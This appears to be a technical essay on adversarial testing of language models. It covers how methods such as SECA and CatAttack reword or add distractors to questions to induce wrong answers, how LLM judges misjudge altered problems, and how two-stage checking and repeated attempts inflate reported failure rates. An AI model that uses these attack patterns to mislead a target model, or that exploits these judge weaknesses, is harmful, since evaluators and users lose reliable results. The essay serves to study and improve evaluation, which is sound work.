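In mathematics, requiring entailment in both directions can also accept too many rewordings. Any two equations for p with the same single solution entail each other, so a rewording that replaces 24 = 2p with p = 12 would pass. The altered input would be valid because its reference answer would still be correct, but it would no longer test whether the model can solve the equation.

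SECA's checker is a language model that has to apply five criteria, of which entailment is only the first:

1. Each question entails the other.
2. The new question adds no information beyond the original question and the answer options.
3. It leaves out no essential information.
4. It preserves the original meaning.
5. It has the same correct answer.

A rewording passes only if it meets all five criteria. They overlap, but the fourth should exclude a rewording like p = 12. The checker also receives the correct answer to the original question, which makes the fifth criterion easier to apply. If both versions can be written in a formal language, a proof checker can determine whether they are equivalent, but most evaluations use a language model instead.

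### SECA: a cheap proposer and a stronger checker

SECA (Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks) searches for rewordings that make a target model choose a wrong option in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. For each question, Liang and colleagues pick the most likely wrong option, and the search tries to raise the probability that the target model gives it.

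1. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap model, writes three rewordings of each of the three best versions so far. In the first round, these are copies of the original question.
2. The program measures the probability of the chosen wrong option after each rewording, and discards any rewording that doesn't beat the best version so far.
3. GPT-4.1 Mini, a more powerful and more expensive model, compares the remaining rewordings with the original question and rejects any that fail a criterion.
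4. The three best versions, old or new, go into the next round, for up to 30 rounds.

The search generates nine rewordings per round and up to 270 per question, but the expensive model checks only the promising ones. It compares each one with the original question rather than the previous version, which limits how far small shifts in meaning can add up. Some shifts still get through. In one published sequence, a question about the "wild progenitor" of maize becomes one about an "ancient" plant and finally a "historical" one.

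The order of the steps saves money but makes the checker's task harder. A rewording that accidentally changes the correct answer will often raise the probability of an option that used to be wrong, as 24 = 3p does for 8. So faulty rewordings are probably more common among those that reach the checker than among all those the cheap model writes.

The target model, Qwen-2.5-7B, chose a wrong option and gave a false explanation at least once in 30 attempts on 10 percent of the questions with the original wording, and on 37 percent with SECA's rewordings. Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of zero for these rewordings. But GPT-4.1 Mini measured this error, and it had already rejected every rewording it considered non-equivalent during the search, so a result of zero was almost guaranteed.

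Their comparison of the checker with two human annotators is much more informative. Here the positive case is an equivalent pair of questions, whereas in the earlier formulas it was a real failure. The checker passed every pair that either annotator considered equivalent, a recall of 1.00. But its precision was only 0.774 by the first annotator's labels and 0.677 by the second's. This means the first annotator judged 23 percent of the rewordings that the checker passed not to be equivalent to the original, and the second judged 32 percent not to be.

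The published ratios all fit a sample of 52 pairs, of which the checker passed 31. The first annotator would have rejected 7 of those 31, and the second 10. With so few pairs, the true share of passed pairs that an annotator would reject could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

Liang and colleagues consider the agreement good enough to justify the checker. It suggests that few real failures were missed, because a checker that passes every good rewording doesn't reject any of them. But it also means that the 37 percent success rate probably includes many cases in which the rewording changed the question. Not all of these are false confirmations, since a rewording can fail the second criterion by adding a harmless detail that leaves the reference answer correct. The share of invalid inputs is therefore probably smaller than the share of non-equivalent ones.

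Sharma and colleagues' judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made errors in both directions. In a sample of 150 examples, the annotators considered between 10 and 20 percent of the pairs it passed not equivalent, and it rejected a similar share of the pairs they considered equivalent. The two annotators agreed with each other no better than they did with the judge, so some of these errors are probably cases where careful people disagree.

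Other altered questions are hard to defend as valid. In one example from Sharma and colleagues, the attack replaces the total number of shares in a company with the "total number per share", which has no clear meaning. The target model reasonably replied that it was unable to answer. Another attack turns a question about the best description of a disease in Tasmanian devils into one about the biological classification of an organism that causes tumours.

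A third example is harder to judge. "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" becomes a question about which companies compete with it in the same industry. The text lists kinds of competitor, such as investment banks and venture debt funds, so a reader who takes "companies" to mean named firms could fairly say that it doesn't answer the question.

### Alterations meant to change the answer

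When an alteration changes the answer, the judge can't rely on the altered input being equivalent to the original. If the alteration changes a number, a program can sometimes recompute the reference answer, as in Xie and colleagues' word problems. Another approach is to turn a true statement into a false one, so that the new reference answer is "false". The check then has to find altered statements that didn't become false.

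*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether programs that translate mathematical reasoning into a formal language preserve an error or silently correct it. The test requires false statements, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 add a small, plausible mistake to each of 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had found free of errors. In one step, GPT-5.2 changed the factors of n² + 5n + 4 from (n + 1)(n + 4) to (n + 2)(n + 3), which made the statement false because the new factors multiply to n² + 5n + 6. Changing numbers and signs by rule is simpler, but it can leave the statement true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd".

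GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus then judged every altered step. They were instructed to trust neither the original nor the altered version and to work out the correct result independently. On average, they found that 2.2 percent of the corruptions, about 280, left the statement correct. The rate was lowest for GSM8K's school problems and higher for the harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that harder statements are more difficult to corrupt.

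The judges may also make more mistakes on harder steps, but a human check of 219 altered steps found no sign of this. Humans agreed with GPT-5.2 least often on GSM8K, at 90 percent, and at least 95 percent of the time on each of the other datasets.

GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three judges, rating more corruptions ineffective than the other two models did, even though it was judging its own work. In seven of its nine disagreements with the human annotators, GPT-5.2 rated a corruption ineffective and the human rated it effective. Cornish and colleagues conclude that the 2.2 percent is, if anything, too high. This follows for GPT-5.2's own rate, but the 2.2 percent is an average that includes two more lenient judges, and the published human comparison covers only GPT-5.2. High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly every corruption works, because a judge that approved everything would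 rarely be wrong. The exact figure matters little, however, because leaving out every rejected step changed none of the main results by more than 0.01.

The 2.2 percent is far lower than the 40 percent of altered problems that failed the hand check in CatAttack. Better models may explain part of the difference, and a single step is easier to check than a whole problem. How the cases were selected probably matters more. Cornish and colleagues judged every corruption, while CatAttack checked only alterations that had already produced a mismatch, which faulty alterations easily do. An evaluator who measures validity on all altered inputs therefore can't assume the same rate holds for the flagged ones.

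### Distractors, hints and ambiguity

Adding a sentence to a problem can change how people read it, even when every original condition stays in place. Whether the altered input is still valid depends partly on how strict the validity rule is.

SECA's second criterion excludes all distractors, because each adds information to the question. Sharma and colleagues also instruct their judge to reject irrelevant additions. Yet one of their attacks appends up to three tokens to the question, and they count the result as equivalent because the addition has no content. In one case, the attack adds the letter A after a question about the suspected cause of an earthquake. The target model continued it as a list of four options and chose a wrong one. The answer was bad, but the added A does look like the start of a list.

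Wang and colleagues were more permissive with AdvGLUE. They skipped human filtering for alterations that add random web addresses or repeat "and true is true" several times, because they considered these valid by definition. Such alterations make up about a fifth of the test set.

*Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) defends distractors more carefully. Its argument is that real problems come with irrelevant information around them, so picking out what matters is part of solving them. To keep the added information irrelevant, the method has three rules:

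1. An added quantity must not be related to the existing quantities or derived from them.
2. It must not have the same unit as any of them.
3. The added text must not give new numerical information about an existing quantity.

For example, a 500-cubic-foot shelter with 8 puppies takes in 19 more and expands to 700 cubic feet. If people adopt three puppies a day, all 27 are gone after nine days, regardless of the shelter's volume.

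The savings advice in CatAttack's shop problem breaks the first and third rules because it gives a percentage of earnings. But the rules also exclude harmless additions, such as the $10 vase in MASTER's problem about glasses, which breaks the second rule even though the question still has a clear answer. This may be acceptable for an automatic generator, since it can write another distractor.

Rules about additions cannot remove an ambiguity that was already in the original problem. In another problem from the same dataset, Dave can carry nine trays at a time and has to pick up 17 from one table and 55 from another. The reference answer is eight trips, because (17 + 55) / 9 = 8. But if Dave clears one table before starting on the other, he needs two trips for the first and seven for the second, or nine in total. Most people would ignore this possibility and divide the total number of trays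 by nine. The adversarial version adds a distance and a time, which obey all three rules, but nine is still a defensible answer for the target model to give.

Hints at a wrong answer are easier to classify. CatAttack's question about whether the answer could be around 175 doesn't state a condition, so the correct answer stays the same and the input is valid. It tests whether the model is swayed by a suggestion, which is a different weakness from being distracted. A combined failure rate wouldn't separate the two. Liang and colleagues exclude explicit instructions such as "Respond falsely", because a model that follows them is only doing what the user wants.

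The main dispute is over distractors that a reasonable reader could take as a condition of the problem. One argument that such inputs are invalid is that readers normally assume a sentence is there for a reason, especially in school problems, where nearly every number matters. If careful readers reach different answers, the problem has no single correct answer, and a mismatch shows only that the target model and the evaluator read the problem differently.

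The counterargument is that someone could read almost any sentence as relevant to the problem. If evaluators excluded every distractor that anyone could take as a condition, they would be left with obviously irrelevant remarks, such as ones about sleeping cats, and could no longer test whether a model recognises plausible but irrelevant information.

A valid input has to be clear, so an altered problem should be rejected if a substantial number of people adopt a second reading, but not merely because a second reading exists. The evaluator can check this with AdvGLUE's voting rule, giving the altered problem to five people and accepting it if at least four reach the reference answer.

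People who solve the altered problem to check its validity shouldn't see the original, because comparing the two versions would show them which sentence the attacker added, and they could ignore it. A judge that receives both versions has the same advantage over the target model, so it may well consider the altered problem clearer than it is. On difficult problems, people will also miss the reference answer for reasons unrelated to the alteration, so a second group has to solve the original to measure how often that happens.

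## How judges err on altered problems

A second-stage judge can reject a real failure or confirm one that never happened. Altered problems make both mistakes more likely. They often resemble problems the judge saw in training, and an automated attacker may have chosen the alteration because it misleads language models.

### Knowledge that contradicts the reference

When an alteration changes the answer, the new reference may contradict what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges handle this conflict by replacing the correct references for about 3,450 factual questions with wrong ones. For example, the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an actor. GPT-4o wrote a sentence-length answer to match each reference, and thirteen judges graded every combination of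 reference and answer. The right verdict depended only on whether the answer matched the reference, so a judge that followed the reference would have done equally well before and after the swap.

The main experiments used two kinds of swap. In a *random swap*, the new reference came from another question with the same type of answer, such as a person or a number. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer as the new reference. The researchers kept only swaps that contradicted the judges' knowledge.

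On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5 to 49.8 percent and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0 to 36.2 percent. Plausible swaps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy less, from 99.1 to 77.1 percent. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset, although the paper describes substantial drops for all the judges. Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning made more difference than size. Qwen3-30B lost 49 points on SciQ after random swaps, while its reasoning version lost 14.

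Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to judges relying on their own knowledge instead of the reference. To test this, they took questions that a judge answered differently from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. The drop almost disappeared. The drop was also larger when the new reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly.

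The explanation is probably right, but the first of these tests supports it less than it appears to. On these questions, the original reference conflicted with the judge's own answer, so a judge that always favored its own answer should have been less accurate with that reference. But accuracy was about the same with both references. Judges may have low confidence in their answers to questions they get wrong.

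Accuracy also differs between the two answers, which matters in a cascade but does not show in the average. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for each answer on SciQ after random swaps.

| Judge | Marks the original answer wrong | Marks the swapped answer right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 24.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.9 | 14.7 |
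| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 74.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 98.8 |

An error in the right-hand column is a false confirmation, meaning the target model gave the new answer and the judge marked it wrong. A cascade prevents most of these errors because its rules accept answers that plainly match the reference without sending them to the judge. An error in the middle column is a missed failure, which the rules can't prevent. In this case, the target model gave the old answer to a question whose answer had changed, and the judge accepted it.

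The reasoning versions do much better in the right-hand column and worse in the middle one. They seem to accept an answer if it matches either the reference or their own knowledge. So an evaluator who chose a reasoning judge for its higher average accuracy could miss more failures.

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies, all with GPT-4o as the judge. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the drop on SciQ from 49 to 34 points for random swaps, but only from 22 to 20 for plausible ones. Showing it examples of swapped references didn't help on this dataset. Making it reason before giving a verdict reduced the drop for plausible swaps to 18 points but increased it for random swaps to 66. They read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. They suggest training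 judges on such conflicts but did not test this.

### A changed number, worked through

These experiments contain no mathematical problems, so applying their results to problems with changed numbers is an inference. If a problem is familiar, the judge may have seen its old answer many times, but it has never seen the new reference answer with that problem. Unlike in the swap experiments, the reference here is true, and the judge can confirm this by reading the question carefully and doing the calculation. But target models can do the same, and *Recitation over Reasoning* reports large losses that suggest they often recite the old solution anyway. A judge is the same kind of system, so it may make the same mistake.

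CatAttack's coin problem, for example, asks for the probability that at least 10 of 12 flips are heads, given that the first two are. The answer is 7/128. If an evaluator changes 10 to 9, at least seven of the remaining ten flips must be heads, rather than eight. There are 120 ways to get exactly seven, which raises the total from 56 to 176 of the 1,024 sequences, so the new reference answer is 176/1,024 = 11/64. Suppose the judge solves the problem before reading the other answers, but recalls 7/128 instead of counting again.

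| Target model's answer | Correct verdict | What the judge concludes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/128 | Real failure | The target model is right and the reference is wrong | Missed failure |
| 17.2 percent | Right answer in another form | The target model is wrong, because 7/128 is 5.5 percent | False confirmation |
| 7/32 | Real failure | The target model is wrong | Correct confirmation |

The error in the top row is the most damaging, because changing a number is meant to expose models that recite the old answer. A judge that only compared 7/128 with 11/64 would have confirmed the failure, so letting the judge overrule the reference does harm here. One precaution is to have the judge list the differences between the two questions before calculating with the new values. This should make recall less likely, although Lee and colleagues' results with reasoning suggest it may not be enough.

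### Problems that are too hard for the judge

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence that judging a solution depends on being able to solve the problem. Judges received a mathematical question and two worked solutions, and had to say whether both, one or neither was correct. The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 90 percent of the time on GSM8K's school problems but only 61 percent on competition problems. The strongest judges recognised more than 95 percent of the pairs in which both solutions were right, but had the most trouble with pairs in which both were wrong.

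When only one of the two solutions was right, the judges tended to choose the one from the generally better model. Their accuracy was often below 20 percent when the weaker model had the right answer. A judge with this bias misses failures, especially when the target model is strong. But these judges are now very old, and they had no reference answer.

A reference answer makes judging easier, but the judge still has to do some mathematics. The best evidence is a re-examination of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. *Omni-MATH* (2024) also introduced Omni-Judge, a small judge trained from Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers evaluated it by its agreement with GPT-4o, and the two judges ranked the models of the time in the same order.

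For *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician edited 647 of the problems and removed 247 that depended on an image, asked for a proof or an estimate, or were otherwise unusable. Five leading models of late 2025 then answered the remaining 4,181, and Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini each graded the answers.

The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8 percent. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. In 14, the reference answer or the problem was faulty, despite the cleaning. In the other 86, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4 percent of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge was wrong on about 280 of all GPT-5's answers, or nearly 7 percent, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake. That is a high error rate when the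 best models get only about 15 percent of the problems wrong.

One of the disagreements shows that a judge can err even when it has a reference answer. The reference was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 had simplified it to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounded up is also 7. The two expressions are equal for every n, but showing this takes a proof. GPT-5 mini found the equality, but Omni-Judge rejected the answer because one expression rounds up and the other doesn't. In an adversarial evaluation, that rejection would falsely confirm a failure.

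The direction of such errors depends on the target model. Gemini 3 Pro's measured accuracy was 12 points lower with Omni-Judge than with GPT-5 mini on the hardest quarter of the problems, and 3 points lower on the easiest quarter. GPT-5's measured accuracy never differed by more than about 2 points between the two judges at any level of difficulty, but the judges disagreed on 8 percent of its answers. Omni-Judge must therefore have accepted many answers that GPT-5 mini rejected and rejected many that GPT-5 mini accepted. Comparing only GPT-5's accuracy under each judge would hide these disagreements.

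Better judges disagree less often. In *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three large open models graded the same answers to these 4,181 problems, and any two of them disagreed on 3.4 to 5.8 percent. Most of the increase in disagreement came on hard problems, where equivalence is difficult to establish.

### Reasoning that sounds right

Judges often receive the target model's whole solution, which can lead them to accept a wrong answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, of at most 14 billion parameters, as judges of answers from two models, one of which was also a judge. Each judge received the question, the reference and the full solution. In 60 to 65 percent of their errors, the three best judges accepted a wrong answer, which would be a missed failure in a second stage.

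That share may be too high. Laddha and colleagues used a program to decide which answers were correct. The program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference, and it counts an answer as wrong whenever it can't extract one. If that answer was right, a judge that accepted it would appear to have made an error. The multiple-choice results suggest that this happened. Most of the best judges scored close to 88 percent on one science test and just under 80 percent on a test of common sense, even though they were shown the correct option. It would be strange for so many different models to stop at the same level unless the program's verdicts were wrong on many of the remaining answers.

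The mathematics results are more useful because they include both GSM8K and GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. The table gives the judges' error rates in percent. The judge could write only ten tokens for a quick verdict, but could work through the case first for a reasoned one.

| Judge | GSM8K, quick | GSM-Plus, quick | GSM8K, reasoned | GSM-Plus, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 9.7 |
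| Qwen3-14B | 1.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 10.0 |

The judges' error rates are about two to four times as high on the altered problems as on the originals, so a judge's accuracy on original problems is a poor guide to its accuracy on altered ones. The alterations may have misled the judges, or the altered set may contain more wrong answers, which these judges grade less accurately than correct ones. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

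Reasoning made all three judges less accurate on both sets. Laddha and colleagues examined a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy on GSM-Plus fell from 96 to 86 percent when it reasoned. It erred mainly on solutions that were partly correct but ended in a wrong answer, where it followed the plausible steps and accepted the conclusion. An evaluator who only needs to know whether two final answers are equivalent can avoid this by reliably extracting the answer and leaving the rest of the solution out of the judge's prompt.

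Judges that look for mistakes in the reasoning itself also object to correct steps. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. Three judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, then assessed whether that step followed. They caught 83 to 95 percent of the altered steps but also objected to 10 to 30 percent of the original ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps and also objected to the most original ones.

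False alarms became far more common when the judges had to search a whole solution. They reported an error in 88 to 94 percent of the altered solutions and in 40 to 55 percent of the intact ones. Even o4-mini, the best of the three, was only 2.3 times as likely to report an error in an altered solution as in an intact one. The judges identified the right step in only 56 to 68 percent of the altered solutions.

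A second-stage judge that confirms failures based on apparent mistakes in the reasoning will therefore produce many false confirmations. It will also confirm cases where the reasoning really is flawed but the final answer is right, which aren't failures under the definition used here.

Gaps in the reasoning had little effect on the verdicts. Mittal and Arike removed up to 70 percent of the steps from the middle of each solution, and the judges still gave an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness. The exact size of the error is uncertain because the reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges. But scores this high are hard to defend when most of the middle of a solution is missing.

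### A different standard from human graders

Even a judge that understands a solution may grade it more leniently or more strictly than a person would. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared four leading models with expert graders on 224 answers from high-school mathematics exams. Although the models had the reference solution and the marking scheme, their scores differed from the experts' by at least two points on 26 to 49 percent of the answers. When a second person graded 50 of the answers, none of the scores differed from the first grader's by that much.

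Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 64 answers. In 26 of these, the main problem was how much to deduct for an error, and the judge often gave credit where the experts gave none. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Both kinds of leniency will make a judge miss failures, because it passes answers that are only roughly correct. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

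This test is harder than judging an adversarial evaluation because students, not a language model, wrote the answers. When models wrote the solutions in the style of students, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of large errors fell from 29 to 13 percent and GPT-5.2's from 41 to 27 percent. Partial credit also leaves more room for disagreement than a verdict on one final answer. These rates therefore don't carry over to a second-stage judge, but the tendency towards leniency may well, particularly if the judge's instructions mention the quality of the solution.

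Better instructions didn't solve the problem. Mao and colleagues added a separate verification step, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of large errors from 29 to 35 percent. Instructions can also make a weak judge too lenient or too strict. When Laddha and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient, its accuracy fell from 87 to 77 percent because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. When they told Phi-4-mini to be strict and let it reason, it rejected right answers and its accuracy fell from 88 to 76 percent. The same instructions changed the accuracy of Qwen3-14B's quick verdicts by less than 0.2 percentage points.

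A judge that grades answers leniently misses failures, while one that checks validity leniently, like SECA's checker, accepts invalid inputs and produces false confirmations. Telling the judge to "be strict" may therefore reduce false confirmations caused by invalid inputs but increase those caused by marking acceptable answers wrong.

### Distracting text in the judge's own input

If the judge reads the altered question, it also reads the sentence that misled the target model. This sentence is more likely to mislead the judge than a random one, because an automated search selected it for its effect on a language model. Some of CatAttack's alterations worked on both DeepSeek V3 and the stronger R1, so a judge is likely to share some of these weaknesses.

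A judge misled by the same text as the target model would usually miss the failure. In CatAttack's triangle problem, for example, a judge might follow the hint to 175, as R1 did, and conclude that the reference answer, 61, is wrong. If the text misleads only the judge, the judge may mistake the target model's right answer for a wrong one, but in a cascade this can happen only when the rules have failed to match that answer with the reference.

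An evaluator could test this directly by giving a judge the same answers with and without the added sentence and counting how many verdicts change. Neither *SLMJURY* nor *RealMath-Eval* includes this comparison, so their results don't measure the size of the effect. The test would be easy to run, since the evaluator already has both versions of every question.

The evaluator can also have the judge solve the original question instead of the altered one, once a validity check has established that the added sentence doesn't change the answer. The validity check must still include the added sentence, but it can be a separate call.

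### What a stronger judge buys

A judge with a correct reference has an easier task than the model that had to find the answer. Evaluators usually choose a judge stronger than the target model, and Ballon and colleagues recommend this, but their own results suggest that the margin in strength is not what matters most. GPT-5 mini is smaller and cheaper than GPT-5, yet it was right in nearly all the disagreements over GPT-5's answers where the reference was sound. In *SLMJURY*, Phi-4-mini has only 3.8 billion parameters, but its quick verdicts on GSM8K were 98 percent accurate, even though one of the models it judged was about eight times its size.

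A judge can be much stronger than the target model and still be unable to solve the altered problem, in which case its extra ability helps very little in checking the reference answer. The 5 × 5 eigenvalue problems in LinAlg-Bench, which almost no model solved, are an extreme case. The judge has to be tested on altered problems with known answers, because a good score on the original questions may come partly from memorization.

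A more capable judge clearly makes fewer mistakes about whether two answers are equivalent, and it is probably less likely to repeat a remembered answer, as GPT-5's small losses in the swap experiments suggest. Greater ability doesn't help when the instructions prevent the judge from using it. One problem in Omni-MATH asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals, but (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 81 + 4 = 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every solution. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the reference as correct. The weaker Omni-Judge accepted the answer, though for the wrong reasons.

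Missing information causes a similar error. Of the 61 problems that originally came with an image, GPT-5 responded that 28 could not be solved without it, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. An alteration that accidentally deletes a condition would produce the same kind of false confirmation. Comparing the two judges wouldn't reveal the error, because they agree. On all the problems that Ballon and colleagues had set aside, GPT-5 mini was wrong in only 7 percent of its disagreements with Omni-Judge, but this figure excludes the 27 responses on which both were wrong. A judge's ability helps here only if its instructions tell it to check whether the question is solvable and allow it to answer that it isn't.

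The choice is harder when the target model is among the strongest available, because no clearly better judge exists. The target's real failures are also more likely to involve problems that the judge can't solve. Yang and colleagues give some idea of how reliable a judge of equal strength is without a reference. They had copies of gpt-oss-120b review each other's answers to the Omni-MATH problems. When a reviewer warned of an error, there was one 86 percent of the time in one arrangement and 64 percent in another.

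A judge in an adversarial evaluation usually has an advantage over those reviewers. Many evaluations attack only questions that the target model first answered correctly, so a judge of similar strength can probably solve most of the originals too. If the alteration was meant to preserve the answer, the judge can work from the original question and its reference answer, which don't contain the text that misled the target. It then mainly has to decide whether the alteration changed the meaning, which may be much easier than solving the altered problem.

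If the alteration was meant to change the answer, the original solution no longer shows which answer is correct. The judge has to solve a new problem that a model as strong as itself may have just failed to solve, so its agreement with the target model is only weak evidence against the reference answer. The evaluator then needs an answer that doesn't depend on another language model's judgement, such as one calculated by a program.

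## How two stages and repeated attempts change the reported failure rate

A judge that makes mistakes can still make the reported failure rate much more accurate, because a case counts only if both stages flag it. Doctors combine imperfect tests in the same way. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes how HIV testing starts with a highly sensitive test, then uses a highly specific one to retest only the people who tested positive.

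### Two checks in series

Let Se₁ and Sp₁ be the sensitivity and specificity of the first stage, and Se₂ and Sp₂ those of the judge. If the two stages err independently, their probabilities of flagging a real failure multiply:

combined sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂.

Any other case also has to pass both stages to become a false confirmation, so the false-positive rates multiply too:

combined specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂).

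The two stages' errors have to be independent both among the real failures and among the other cases. Within each group, an error by one stage must not make an error by the other more likely.

Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 altered problems and the target model really fails on 60 of them. The first stage flags 58 of these 60 and 94 of the other 940. The judge then confirms 95 percent of the real failures it receives and 20 percent of the false alarms.

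| | Real failures | Other cases | Precision | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All altered problems | 60 | 940 | | 6.0% (true) |
| Flagged by the first stage | 58 | 94 | 38% | 15.2% |
| Confirmed by the judge | 55 | 19 | 75% | 7.4% |

The combined sensitivity is 0.967 × 0.95, or 92 percent, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 percent. The judge removes three real failures and 75 false ones, which brings the reported rate much closer to the true rate.

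The remaining gap of 1.4 points is the difference between 19 false confirmations and five missed failures. Because these errors offset each other, a reported rate can be right even when many cases are misjudged. If the judge confirmed only 5 percent of the other cases, the reported rate would be almost exactly 6.0 percent, but about five of the confirmed failures would be false and five real ones would be missed.

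Precision also depends on how often the target model fails. Suppose a more robust model has only 20 real failures and both stages keep the same error rates. The judge then confirms about 18 real failures and 20 false ones, for a reported rate of 3.8 percent, nearly twice the true one. The weaker model fails three times as often as the robust one, but its reported rate is only about twice as high. The same judge can therefore understate the difference between two models while overstating both failure rates.

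### When both stages err on the same problems

The 20 percent in this example is the judge's error rate on cases that the first stage has already flagged. An evaluator may know only the judge's error rate on ordinary cases. The two rates are equal if the stages err independently, but some problems, such as those with complicated answers, are hard for both stages.

Suppose one in five of the other 940 cases involves a hard problem and the rest involve easy ones. The two stages still err independently within each group.

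| | Hard | Easy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that aren't real failures | 188 | 752 | 940 |
| First stage flags | 40% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Judge would confirm | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Both stages wrong | 45 | 2 | 47 |

Both stages have the same average error rates as before, but the judge now confirms 47 of the 94 falsely flagged cases instead of 19, because most of the cases that reach it are hard ones, on which its error rate is 60 percent. The reported failure rate rises from 7.4 to 10.2 percent, and precision drops from 75 to 54 percent.

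In general, if the stages have false-positive rates f₁ and f₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then

probability that both are wrong = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)).

With a correlation of only 0.25, the example gives 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.05. Because each stage is wrong in a fairly small share of cases, even a modest correlation can more than double the number of false confirmations.

If the two stages' errors are correlated, the evaluation keeps more of the real failures, because both stages tend to miss the same ones. The benefit is small in this example, where the evaluation would at best keep 57 of the 60 real failures instead of 55.

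*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) shows how far the independence assumption can fail, using data from a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. Among 1,299 people without cancer, the first test was wrongly positive for 129 and the second for 111. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have had two false positives, but 63 did.

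Language models also share errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed eight judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to competition problems. On average, the judges accepted about half of the wrong answers. If they had erred independently at that rate, at least six judges would have accepted the same wrong answer in about 15 percent of cases. At least six did so in a third of cases. In an adversarial evaluation, accepting a wrong answer would mean missing a failure.

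### Searching until the judge confirms

So far, each problem has had one altered version. An automated attacker usually makes several attempts at each question and records a failure if any of them succeeds. If every attempt has a probability p of a false confirmation and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of correct answers as failures (p = 1 percent), then with 15 attempts per question, the maximum in MASTER, it can report a failure on 14 percent of the questions that the target model never gets wrong.

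A search that stops at the first confirmed success selects for the judge's wrong confirmations. The attacker tries again after each rejection, but a single wrong confirmation ends the search and is recorded as the result. If the attacker can't make the target model fail on a question, any success the search reports is a judge error.

Iyengar's formula for a related problem, picking one accepted answer from many samples, makes the effect easier to see. For a single question, let a be the chance that an attempt produces a confirmed real failure, and s the chance that it produces any confirmation. Then

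probability of ending with a real failure = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The first factor is the precision for that question, which stays the same as attempts increase. The second is the probability that the judge confirms anything, which grows with the number of attempts. Overall precision still falls, because the questions that take many attempts are mostly those with a low a / s.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are vulnerable, and each attempt on one of them has a 20 percent chance of producing a confirmed real failure. The other 900 can't be broken. Every attempt on any question also has a 1 percent chance of a false confirmation.

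| Attempts allowed | Confirmed failures | Real ones | Precision | Precision on the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 113 | 66 | 58% | 46% |
| 15 | 223 | 92 | 41% | 9% |

With 15 attempts, the search finds real failures on nearly all the vulnerable questions, but it reports more than twice as many failures as are real. Of the failures first reported on the fifteenth attempt, 91 percent are false.

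*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the reverse kind of search, in which a model keeps trying until a checker accepts its answer as correct. The later the first acceptance comes, the more likely it is to be false. The paper also reports a test in which three mathematicians with doctorates examined 100 accepted answers from each of three groups, without knowing which group an answer came from. They rejected 28 percent of the answers first accepted on the first or second attempt, 35 percent of those first accepted on the third or fourth, and 49 percent of those first accepted on the fifth to eighth.

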